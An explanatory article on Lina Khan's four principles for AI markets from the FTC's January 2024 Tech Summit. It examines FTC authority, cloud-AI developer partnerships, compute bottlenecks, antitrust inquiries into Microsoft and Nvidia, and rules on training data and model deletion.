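# Lina Khan's principles for AI markets at the FTC's January 2024 Tech Summit

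## What Khan said and what the FTC can enforce

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and shares enforcement of antitrust law, which targets monopolies and anticompetitive conduct, with the Justice Department. Lina Khan chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025. On January 25, 2024, she opened the agency's first technology summit on artificial intelligence by explaining how it meant to apply existing law to the companies that build and sell AI. In February the FTC's technology office published an excerpt from her remarks that lists four principles, on bottlenecks, business models, liability and remedies.

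The summit ran online for half a day and was open to anyone. Khan was scheduled to speak for ten minutes, just after a welcome from the FTC's chief technology officer, Stephanie Nguyen. Three panels of an hour each followed, the first on chips and cloud computing, the second on data and models, and the third on consumer applications. The speakers included an economist from Ofcom (the British communications regulator), a chip entrepreneur, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, and the chief scientist for neural networks at the software company Databricks. Two other commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, spoke between panels. That day the FTC also announced an inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers.

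### The agency's powers

Nearly everything Khan described rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and, to protect consumers, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the tests in the FTC's (2025) overview of its authority, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

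The competition half of Section 5 covers any conduct that would violate the two main antitrust statutes, the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act. How much further it reaches is disputed. After the summit, the law firm Paul, Weiss warned clients that Khan's FTC read Section 5 broadly enough to challenge conduct outside both statutes. That reading has persisted since she left the agency. In September 2026, Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner, argued for using this standalone power, which the agency has rarely invoked, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*.

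When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can bring a case before an administrative judge, with appeals to the commissioners and then to a federal court. It can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction. Many cases end instead with a consent order, which the company can sign without admitting liability. A company that later violates a final order faces a civil penalty for each violation. A first breach of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its injunction power to win refunds for consumers.

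Mergers come under the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies planning a large enough deal must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait while the agencies review it. According to an FTC staff post, the FTC sued in 2021 to stop the chip company Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, and Nvidia gave up the following year. But convertible notes, a form of debt that later turns into shares, require no notice until they convert. Nylen (2024), in *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns*, reported that Google and Amazon had used such notes to invest in the AI developer Anthropic.

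The FTC can also study a market under Section 6(b) of the Act, which lets it order companies to answer written questions without accusing them of anything. These studies can take years, Nylen noted, and the agency may use what it learns to open an investigation or help one already under way.

To write a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and must offer hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. A speech requires neither. Even the commissioners' formal guidance does not "have the force or effect of law", according to the FTC's index of such documents, and a chair's speech or a staff blog post has less authority still. The chair and staff can use them to warn companies where the agency intends to look, but the next chair can abandon the plan without any procedure. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts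 on AI* reported that at least three posts on AI by Khan's staff had been removed from the agency's website, though the excerpt from her summit remarks was still there in November 2025.

Some lawyers distrust nonbinding statements because they can still change behavior. In a letter to the FTC, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) quoted Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor as chair, who had objected to agencies using policy statements to announce "de facto rules" without the safeguards of rulemaking. The same objection applies to speeches if companies treat them as law.

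### The AI stack

Khan's principles refer repeatedly to the "AI stack", meaning the layers needed to make and sell AI: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. For example, when a shopper asks an online shoe shop's chatbot about a refund, the chat window is the application, which the shop probably rents from a software company. The software passes the question to a language model that a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has trained on an enormous amount of text and hosts for paying customers, an arrangement the FTC calls model-as-a-service. The model runs in a data center owned by a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, where specialized chips called GPUs supply the compute, the processing power needed to train the model and produce each answer.

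Most of those GPUs come from Nvidia, according to the account of the first panel in Internet & Technology Law's *No Exceptions for AI* (2024). Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told that panel that one company predominates in designing the most advanced chips and another in manufacturing them, and that a single company makes the lithography equipment the manufacturer needs. The FTC published the remark in a collection of quotations. Cath's *Is “More Clouds” the Future We Want?* (2024) reports that he also said concentration increases from applications down to chips.

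A single company can operate in several layers. Google rents out cloud capacity, trains models and sells applications, so it can both supply and compete with the firm behind the shoe shop's chatbot. Two weeks after the summit, Khan told Axios (*FTC chair Khan*, 2024) that she was watching for companies that extend their dominance from one layer into the next.

### The four principles

In the order of the FTC's excerpt, the principles are these:

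1. The FTC will scrutinize bottlenecks, inputs or sales channels that rivals need and that one or a few firms control. It wants to know whether dominant firms with control over cloud infrastructure or GPUs can impose coercive terms or charge extractive fees.
2. The agency will look at how business models drive incentives, since the need for training data gives companies a further reason to collect information about people. That need does not excuse violations of privacy, security or competition law, and companies must delete models they trained on unlawfully acquired data as well as the data.
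3. Liability should follow "capability and control". The FTC will therefore look upstream, toward the suppliers of a tool as well as its users, for whoever drives or enables the lawbreaking.
4. Remedies should set "bright-line rules" on how companies develop, use and manage the inputs to AI, and should put some data off limits for training altogether.

The first principle is worded more cautiously than its tone suggests. Khan said antitrust guards against bottlenecks "achieved through illegal tactics" and against unlawful abuse of monopoly power. A company that controls a scarce chip because it makes the best one has not broken the law for that reason alone.

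The FTC's orders alone cannot deliver everything the fourth principle promises. Khan's example is the order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security purposes after its system led to false accusations of shoplifting. The ban binds only Rite Aid, though other retailers may read it as a warning. The FTC Act lets the agency seek penalties from other companies that knowingly repeat a practice the commissioners have condemned, but only if they condemned it in a litigated administrative case, and Rite Aid settled. So the "rules of the road for AI" that Khan spoke of establishing were largely lessons that other companies might draw from settlements.

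Accounts of the speech differ on the number of principles. *FTC Chair Khan Emphasizes Vigilance in Antitrust Oversight of AI Industry* (2024), a client note from Winston & Strawn, lists three and leaves out bottlenecks. Paul, Weiss lists the same three. Khan may have set bottlenecks apart from the other principles when she spoke, but the published text puts them first. That text is more than a transcript, because its notes cite an order the FTC announced on February 1, a week after the summit, against Blackbaud, a software company that had suffered a data breach. Several notes also refer to earlier notes by numbers that do not match those on the page, presumably because staff took them from a longer document.

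### "No AI exemption"

Khan's principles share one premise, that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." She had said almost the same thing in April 2023, when she and officials from three other federal agencies jointly pledged in an FTC release to enforce their existing laws against harmful automated systems.

Section 5 bans deception without mentioning any technology, so it covers a false promise whether it comes from a salesperson, a sign or a chatbot. If the shoe shop uses its chatbot to promise refunds it never intends to pay, the FTC can bring a case without an AI statute. The agency had applied the same reasoning to earlier technology. A week before the summit, FTC technologists recalled a 1994 complaint against Hayes, a modem maker whose advertisements described certain competing modems as a "bomb" waiting to go off, and the case of Syncronys, which falsely claimed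 in 1996 that its software would double a computer's memory.

Khan relied on existing law, which was faster because she did not have to wait for Congress. In April 2023 the European Union was negotiating a new AI law, and some Americans wanted something similar, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will ‘not hesitate to crack down’*. A new statute can create duties that apply before anyone is harmed, such as testing a model before release or obtaining a license. Section 5 contains no general duty of that kind, so the FTC has to find and prove conduct that misleads people, injures them or damages competition. If the shoe shop's chatbot is merely unhelpful, and nobody made false claims for it or suffered substantial injury, the agency has little basis for a case.

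Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies must obey the FTC Act, but people disagree about what it requires of them, and the excerpt is tentative on this question. It says that hosted-model companies "may be violating the law" if they deceive users about how they collect data, and says the same of companies that deceptively change their terms of service to their own advantage. For both statements, the notes cite a post on the FTC's own technology blog and no court ruling.

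Ferguson has rejected some of Khan's applications of the law while keeping the general claim. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for what the FTC calls ideological objectives. In the proposal, which was not final when Reed Smith summarized it, the FTC repeats that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. In a public comment, Sayyed (2026) called that point consistent with decades of practice and listed four recent cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about how well AI products performed. Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency should not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In September he said it was not the time for new laws (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents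 are your problem*).

### The lesson of Web 2.0

Khan and Ferguson disagree about when to act. To argue for acting early, Khan compared AI with the Web 2.0 era, according to Winston & Strawn's summary. In that period, from the mid-2000s, social networks and other platforms built on users' own content took over much of the internet. Khan said power consolidated in a few companies, and that the results included privacy violations and harm to independent journalism. Paul, Weiss reported that she also counted past aerospace mergers among the government's missteps, and wanted policy choices made before a handful of firms controlled the key AI tools. Slaughter told the summit that a "hands off" approach to big data and social media had left the agency playing "catch up".

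Enforcing the same laws sooner is a sensible response to AI if the FTC had the power to check the platforms and failed to use it, but it will help less if the laws were too weak. WilmerHale's *FTC Hosts Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the commissioners mostly blamed the agency's own inaction. But in her Axios interview, Khan acknowledged that her enforcement tools were limited and that companies might treat FTC fines as a cost of doing business. Asked to support her claim that even failed lawsuits deter abuses, she offered one example, the Justice Department's attempt in the 1990s to break up Microsoft.

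Ferguson draws a nearly opposite lesson from American history. In dissents he wrote as a commissioner, which Zweifel-Keegan quotes, he credited the country's commercial success partly to "its tolerant attitude toward innovation and new industry" and argued for giving AI companies room before regulators step in. If the agency acts early, it may block arrangements that would have done no harm, but if it waits, it may face a monopoly that the courts are reluctant to undo. Khan thought waiting too long was the more dangerous mistake in AI, because a few companies already controlled the data, cloud services and computing power that startups relied on.

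## Whether control of chips, cloud computing and data threatens competition

Khan's principle about bottlenecks depends on the claims that AI developers cannot do without certain inputs and that the few companies selling those inputs have reason to use them against rivals. FTC staff had argued for both claims in a June 2023 blog post, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, naming compute, data and talent as the inputs.

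Developers need the most compute for pre-training, the stage in which they build a general-purpose model from scratch. Fine-tuning, which adapts a pre-trained model to a particular job, takes much less, and a technique called LoRA lets developers do it on consumer GPUs. But fine-tuning requires a pre-trained model, so a newcomer must pay to train one, make a deal with a company that has one, or use one that its maker has released to the public.

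Established companies also have years of data from their own users and better tools for collecting more. That advantage is probably largest in fields such as medicine and finance, where a newcomer would struggle to gather enough data. Few engineers know how to build large models, and the staff feared that powerful employers would use noncompete clauses to keep these engineers from joining rivals.

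### How a supplier could exploit a bottleneck

Besides coercive terms and extractive fees, Khan was concerned that dominant firms might deepen the "moats" that protect them from competitors. For example, a startup that wants to sell chatbots to online shops might rent its GPUs from a cloud provider that has its own chatbot. The provider could require the startup to buy its database service as well (tying) or to use no other cloud (exclusive dealing). It could charge the startup a steep "egress fee" to move its data elsewhere. It could also serve its own chatbot team first when GPUs run short, or bundle its chatbot with office software that the shops already use. The FTC staff added that generative AI products can improve as more people use them, so a firm that gained a lead by these methods might keep it even after it stopped using them.

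A provider's motive for doing this is less obvious, since turning away a customer means losing the profit on the sale. Suppose the provider earns $1 million a year in profit from the startup, and cutting it off would send $3 million in profit to another developer. If the provider owns 20% of that developer, its share is $600,000, which is less than the $1 million it loses, but if it owns 40%, its share is $1.2 million and it comes out ahead. During a shortage, it can also rent the same GPUs to somebody else, so turning the startup away costs it almost nothing.

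This is the best reason to worry about cloud providers investing in AI developers while compute is scarce. But during a shortage, a startup may also be unable to get GPUs for an innocent reason, such as the provider having sold them to a bigger customer.

Many of these tactics are often legal, which is why Khan limited her principle to unlawful conduct. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is not unlawful in itself, and that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with. Extractive fees are therefore the hardest of Khan's three examples to challenge in court. A high price for a scarce GPU usually breaks no antitrust law, but a contract that punishes customers for buying a competitor's chips might, if the seller has monopoly power and the contract shuts competitors out. Allowing high prices also has an economic purpose, since the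 prospect of high profits helps persuade companies to design chips and build data centers.

### The study of three partnerships

The inquiry that the FTC announced on the day of the summit was its main attempt to find out whether any of this was happening. By a 3–0 vote, the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over their agreements, their reasons for making them and their own analyses of the effects on competition. The companies supplied information until September 2024. Staff presented the findings the following January in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which also gathers these publicly reported sums:

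| Partnership | Cloud provider's investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion, in two rounds of $4 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the second round |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The cloud providers received equity or rights to profits in return for their investments, and the agreements also gave them a share of some revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly held nonvoting shares in Anthropic, while Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Some of the companies had recognized internally that a cloud provider might eventually buy its partner outright.

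Influence varied more across the partnerships. One person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for over three years, and Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a much better model for its own customers.

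The terms that give cloud providers access to their partners' information are harder to explain as ordinary financing, because all three providers build models that may compete with their partners' models. At least one provider could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another called its partnership a "bridge" to becoming a significant developer itself. One of the five companies wrote about the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. Cloud providers can also see how heavily customers use the models they host for other developers, and Microsoft's catalog alone had nearly 1,700 models in 2024.

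Leaving a partner would be slow and expensive. Software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, works only with Nvidia's chips, and developers can rent Amazon's and Google's own AI chips only from those companies. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

The developers got a lot in return, including help from the cloud providers' engineers, access to the providers' business customers and discounted compute. Some of the discounts were much larger than those the providers advertised. The staff could not tell how they compared with discounts that other large customers had negotiated privately, because the staff had not asked about those.

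Two documents about GPUs come closest to evidence of harm. In one, an internal document, a cloud provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share and that this encouraged "hoarding behavior". In the other, from 2023, a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs in bursts but could not commit to long contracts. The staff did not know whether that was still true. Although both documents describe a shortage in which large, reliable buyers came first, neither describes a provider refusing to serve a startup to protect its partner. The staff concealed many company names to protect confidential information, so outsiders often cannot tell who wrote a passage or whether two passages concern the same company.

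### Circular spending

In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The FTC staff call this circular spending because much of the investor's money returns to it as payment for its services. Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, or about $1.18 for every dollar invested.

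Amazon keeps only part of the money that returns, because it has to supply the computing power. If a dollar's worth of cloud services costs Amazon 60 cents to provide (an invented figure), it spends $2.4 billion to serve Anthropic's $4 billion of orders and keeps $1.6 billion. Its stake then costs a net $2.4 billion, mostly the expense of supplying compute. Amazon saves the $1.6 billion only if it would not otherwise have sold that capacity. In a shortage, it could have earned the same amount from another customer, and the investment would have cost it the full $4 billion.

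The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One cloud provider reasoned that if its partner failed, it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally. At least one provider publicly insisted that investments and cloud commitments were decided separately by different teams, but documents from several companies suggested otherwise. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

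A rival cloud provider could therefore no longer compete for $4 billion of Anthropic's spending. That could be harmful if most large AI developers had made similar promises and the rival had nobody else to sell to, but the figures don't show whether either was true. Anthropic divided its promises between Amazon and Google, so neither had secured all its business. The figures also don't show whether other startups paid more for GPUs or went without. Anthropic may have benefited most, since it needed money and compute and got them together.

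### The dissents

All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, according to the FTC's announcement, but the two Republicans objected to its fifth section, which covers possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study of three deals, completed within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the deals. He wrote that the agency should not have published "speculation about what the future may hold" and that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

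He had a strong case, because the staff themselves wrote that they had not assessed the effects on competition, which would have required facts from companies outside the study. Khan was less careful in the FTC's announcement, where she said the report shed light on how such partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff had found contracts that make it hard to leave. They had also found signs that the partners' enormous needs left less compute for everyone else, but they had not established that this reduced competition.

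Neither dissenter thought the cloud providers were harmless. Ferguson wanted the FTC to make sure that "Big Tech incumbents do not control AI innovators" to protect themselves from competition. Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. Ferguson's larger disagreement with Khan was that he thought AI might be the greatest challenge to the big technology companies since they became dominant. If he is right, the partnerships could finance the challengers or bring them under the incumbents' control, and heavy-handed regulation could do damage either way.

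### Competition since the study

The 2023 staff post suggested judging whether compute would keep newcomers out by how well freely available models keep up with private ones. The freely available models have kept up fairly well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

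A startup that wants to sell chatbots to shops can therefore avoid paying OpenAI or Anthropic if it accepts slightly older performance. This greatly weakens the case that models are a bottleneck. It weakens the case for compute less, because the startup still needs chips to run the model. And the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, about six months behind, came from Amazon, an established company.

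Anthropic's own growth is the best evidence that a young company can succeed despite these contracts. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). But all three big cloud providers backed Anthropic, since Microsoft had joined Amazon and Google in November 2025 with an agreement to invest up to $5 billion. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the prospects of a developer with no such backer. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though revenue was still growing fast. It also had an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A developer that has to promise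 such sums still depends on suppliers of compute, even if it can choose among them.

The partnerships have become larger and less exclusive. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technologies, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to WDBO's *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS*. Amazon's investment matched Anthropic's promised spending in the 2023 deal but covers at most a quarter of it in this one, so Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers or other investors. The spending is therefore less circular, but Anthropic's average annual commitment to Amazon has grown from $800 million to more than $10 billion.

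Amazon had made a similar arrangement with OpenAI two months earlier, investing $50 billion alongside a $100 billion cloud deal, GeekWire reported. Later that April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells. So one of the restrictions that had worried the FTC staff ended through bargaining rather than an FTC order. Customers should gain from being able to buy OpenAI's models from more than one cloud provider. But much of OpenAI's new business has gone to Amazon, so the change is better evidence that the largest cloud providers compete with each other than that smaller ones can compete with them.

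### The Microsoft and Nvidia inquiries

The FTC is now gathering some of the evidence its study lacked, though mostly about a different bottleneck. Under Khan, it opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). Ferguson continued the investigation, and in early 2026 the FTC sent legal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026).

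The investigators want to know whether Microsoft makes Windows, Office and other products harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds, and whether it bundles AI and security software into them. The suspected bottleneck is the office software that most companies already use, which Microsoft may be using to win cloud and AI customers. About a third of the questions the FTC sent Microsoft in late 2024 concerned AI, reflecting a worry that Microsoft had dropped some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor.

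Microsoft has loosened some of its licensing rules and says certain features work differently on other clouds for technical reasons. In October 2026, *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on a survey in which US technology leaders said they chose Microsoft's cloud mainly to avoid fees. Customers have an interest in complaining about prices, so such a survey is a reason to examine the contracts but little more. As of February, the FTC had not decided whether to bring a case.

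In 2024 the Justice Department was looking into complaints about Nvidia, including an allegation that it threatened to punish customers who also bought chips from its competitors, Fortune (2024) reported. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit". Both accounts could be true, since a company can make the best chip and still use threats to keep customers from trying a competitor's. If investigators could prove the threats, they would have much stronger grounds for a case than Nvidia's market share or prices alone. How far the investigation got is unclear. King and Nylen (2024) reported in *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* that the department had sent the company a subpoena, but Nvidia denied this the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*.

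Nvidia faces new competition from its own customers, including Amazon. By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. But a developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's becomes more dependent on Amazon's cloud, which is the only place to rent Trainium chips.

In a newer inquiry, the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq to avoid a merger review, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Groq is a startup that designs chips for running trained AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and several other executives without buying the company. Nvidia made a similar deal with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion for a license and hiring 109 of its staff. FTC staff had already noted in 2025 that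 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each gave a senior job to the head of an AI startup as part of a deal with it.

Nvidia can point out that its license is not exclusive and that Groq still exists. To win, the government would have to show that the deal worked like a merger even though control of Groq never changed hands. The Next Web reported that investigators could seek fines but were unlikely to undo the deal. Groq was once among the most credible independent challengers to Nvidia in its part of the market, and it has been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild. So even a successful case might come too late to restore the competition Groq offered, which is the kind of outcome Khan hoped to prevent by acting early.

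## Whether the demand for training data conflicts with promises to customers

Khan's second principle describes an incentive to misuse people's data, and her fourth describes how the FTC should respond. She compared AI training with behavioral advertising, in which platforms choose ads based on what people do online. Advertisers pay more for better targeting, so platforms keep collecting data. Khan argued in the FTC excerpt that model training could "further incentivize surveillance" in the same way. Her answer was to ban some uses of data and to require model deletion, the destruction of models built on unlawfully obtained data.

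The comparison is imperfect because an advertiser wants to know about a particular person, while a developer mostly wants a lot of varied, well-written text and can often use it with the names removed. But developers need an enormous amount. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which FTC staff equated to roughly 112 million novels in their 2025 report on AI partnerships. The staff wrote that developers had already used much of the public internet, and training on AI-generated text can make models worse. That makes private messages and photos more valuable, and the companies that hold them have often promised to protect them.

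### A hotel's chatbot

In January 2024, FTC staff published a post about this conflict of interest at model-as-a-service companies, the developers that host their own models for customers. The 2025 staff report uses "model-as-a-service" for cloud platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that offer many developers' models. Khan's principles concern developers that host their own models, though a cloud platform that handles customers' messages has similar incentives.

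Suppose a hotel rents a model to answer guests' questions. A guest writes that she uses a wheelchair and will arrive at midnight, and the hotel's software sends her message to the developer's servers, where the model composes a reply. The developer now has the message, which includes information about her health. It can also count messages, and if the hotel sends twice as many in June as in May, business is probably picking up. Under the staff's reasoning, the developer's position depends on what it does next:

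| What the developer does | Likely position under Section 5 |
|---|---|
| Uses messages to produce replies and counts them to bill the hotel | Lawful |
| Trains on messages after explaining this clearly and getting consent | Usually lawful |
| Trains on messages after promising not to | Deception |
| Hides the training from a hotel that would otherwise have chosen another developer | Possible deception by omission |
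| Uses message counts to track the hotel's growth and help its own competing booking service | Possible unfair method of competition |

The staff wrote that developers must keep commitments they make in advertisements or online marketplaces, as well as those in contracts, and that they may not use "workarounds". For example, a developer that had its model paraphrase the guests' messages and then trained on the paraphrases would probably still be breaking a promise not to train on the messages. If the hotel tells guests that nobody else will see their messages, it may be deceiving them even if the developer keeps every promise.

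The case about message counts would be the hardest to win. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a speech to technology investors and founders a month after the summit, Khan said startups feared "unwittingly feeding competitively sensitive data back to major AI firms", but she gave no example of it happening. To support the idea that this could be an unfair method of competition, FTC staff cited an agency policy statement and a comment the agency had sent to the Copyright Office, but no case. A developer could also argue that most suppliers learn how busy their customers are, as the laundry that washes the hotel's sheets does. The FTC would need evidence that the developer had used the information against the hotel and that competition had suffered.

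### Omissions and rewritten terms

The staff's example of an omission was a photo app whose developer said it would not use facial recognition on people's pictures unless they turned the feature on. The developer left out that this was true only in some places. The FTC treated the omission like an outright lie. A developer that advertises its strong encryption to hotels but doesn't tell them it trains models on their messages runs the same risk.

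On February 13, 2024, the FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) addressed companies that later change their promises. Suppose the hotel signed up under terms that ruled out training. A year later, the developer rewrites a paragraph deep in those terms and starts training on every message it has stored, including the old ones. FTC staff warned that announcing such a change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" may be unfair or deceptive. The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025) reprinted that warning.

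Developers can still change their terms, but Khan and her staff described the proper procedure differently. In the January post, the staff called for conspicuous notice and "affirmative express consent" before a company puts consumers' data to a new use. In her February speech, Khan said only that companies should have to "actively notify" people. If only notice is required, the developer can email the hotel and start training when nobody replies, rather than having to wait for the hotel to agree.

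Libbie Canter, a privacy lawyer, noted that the January post "is not legally binding". The staff could reply that Section 5 is binding and that the post described how the FTC had already applied it. Two decades earlier, the agency had accused Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, of changing its privacy policy, without telling customers, so that it could share their data, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). That reply is good for broken promises and secret changes to old ones but weaker for the consent requirement, because a settlement shows what one company accepted, not what a court would require of another.

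VentureBeat had the opposite complaint, that the February warning came too late. It pointed to a change Google had made in July 2023.

### The orders Khan relied on

Of the four main orders that Khan cited on data and remedies, two involved AI systems. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy beforehand, used many low-quality images and got thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search and publicly accuse innocent customers. Besides the five-year ban, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held them to delete them too.

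Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and one employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC also accused Ring of using videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring had claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but buried this claim in its terms of service and privacy policy. The company agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to delete videos and facial data obtained before 2018, along with anything derived from those videos, including models. Ring denied breaking the law, according to ITPro's *Amazon's Ring agrees to $5.8m settlement*. Rite Aid also disputed allegations about its use of facial recognition, according to Zboraj's *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*.

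The other two orders were about location data. X-Mode, a data broker, sold data that could reveal visits to reproductive health clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters. The FTC banned it and its successor, Outlogic, from selling or sharing sensitive location data. InMarket used people's movements to target advertising without fully telling them, and the FTC banned it from selling, sharing or licensing precise location data. Both companies had to delete the location data they had collected unless people agreed to let them keep it or they made it anonymous or otherwise harmless. X-Mode's order also covered models and algorithms made from the data, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. InMarket may not sell products trained on sensitive information, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Finalizes Deal Blocking Sensitive Location Data Tracking* (2024).

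Ring is the best evidence for Khan's second principle, because it had private recordings, wanted better algorithms and used the recordings without asking. Rite Aid's main offense was using an unreliable system carelessly, which has little to do with demand for training data. Its ban is also an odd example of data being "off the table for training models", as Khan put it, since it covers the use of a tool. Amazon's settlement over its Alexa voice assistant, which Khan did not cite in the excerpt, is a better example than Rite Aid. It prohibited Amazon from training algorithms on certain voice recordings and location data, including children's, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023).

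In her February speech, Khan said sensitive health, location and browsing data were off limits for training. The four orders made that data off limits only for the companies that signed them, and none of the orders involved a large language model.

### Whether deletion is out of proportion

Before Ring, the FTC had ordered companies including Everalbum, Cambridge Analytica and the weight-loss app Kurbo to delete algorithms. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Commissioner Slaughter, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), argued that a company should not profit from data it collected illegally or from algorithms it developed with that data. She said the FTC's authority to use the remedy came from its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

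Tailoring is difficult when the unlawful data is a tiny part of a large model. If the hotel's guest messages came to 15 million tokens, they would be one millionth of a training set as large as Llama 3's. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion. In their January post, the staff described past orders as covering products developed "in whole or in part" with unlawful data. Taken literally, that wording would require the developer to destroy a model that cost about $1 billion because of one hotel's messages.

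The usual reply is that deleting only the messages would leave the developer with whatever the model had learned from them, which is very hard to remove. A company that only has to delete the data may also lose almost nothing, since first violations rarely bring a civil penalty. These are good reasons for some sanction, but they do not justify destroying the whole model, which probably gains very little from a millionth of its training data. The case for destruction is much stronger if the developer fine-tuned a version for hotels mainly on the guests' messages. The FTC could then order the developer to destroy that version and let it keep the original model.

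Rite Aid, Ring, X-Mode and InMarket all settled, so no court had to decide how much unlawful data would justify deleting a model. A company that fought an order could argue that destroying a valuable model punishes the company instead of preventing further harm, and it might win if the FTC had asked for too much.

### Scraping and creative work

Khan also wanted "clear boundaries" on scraping (the automated copying of websites) and on the use of creators' work for training. The FTC had held a workshop with creative professionals who feared that generative AI would appropriate and devalue their work, and it later published a report on their concerns.

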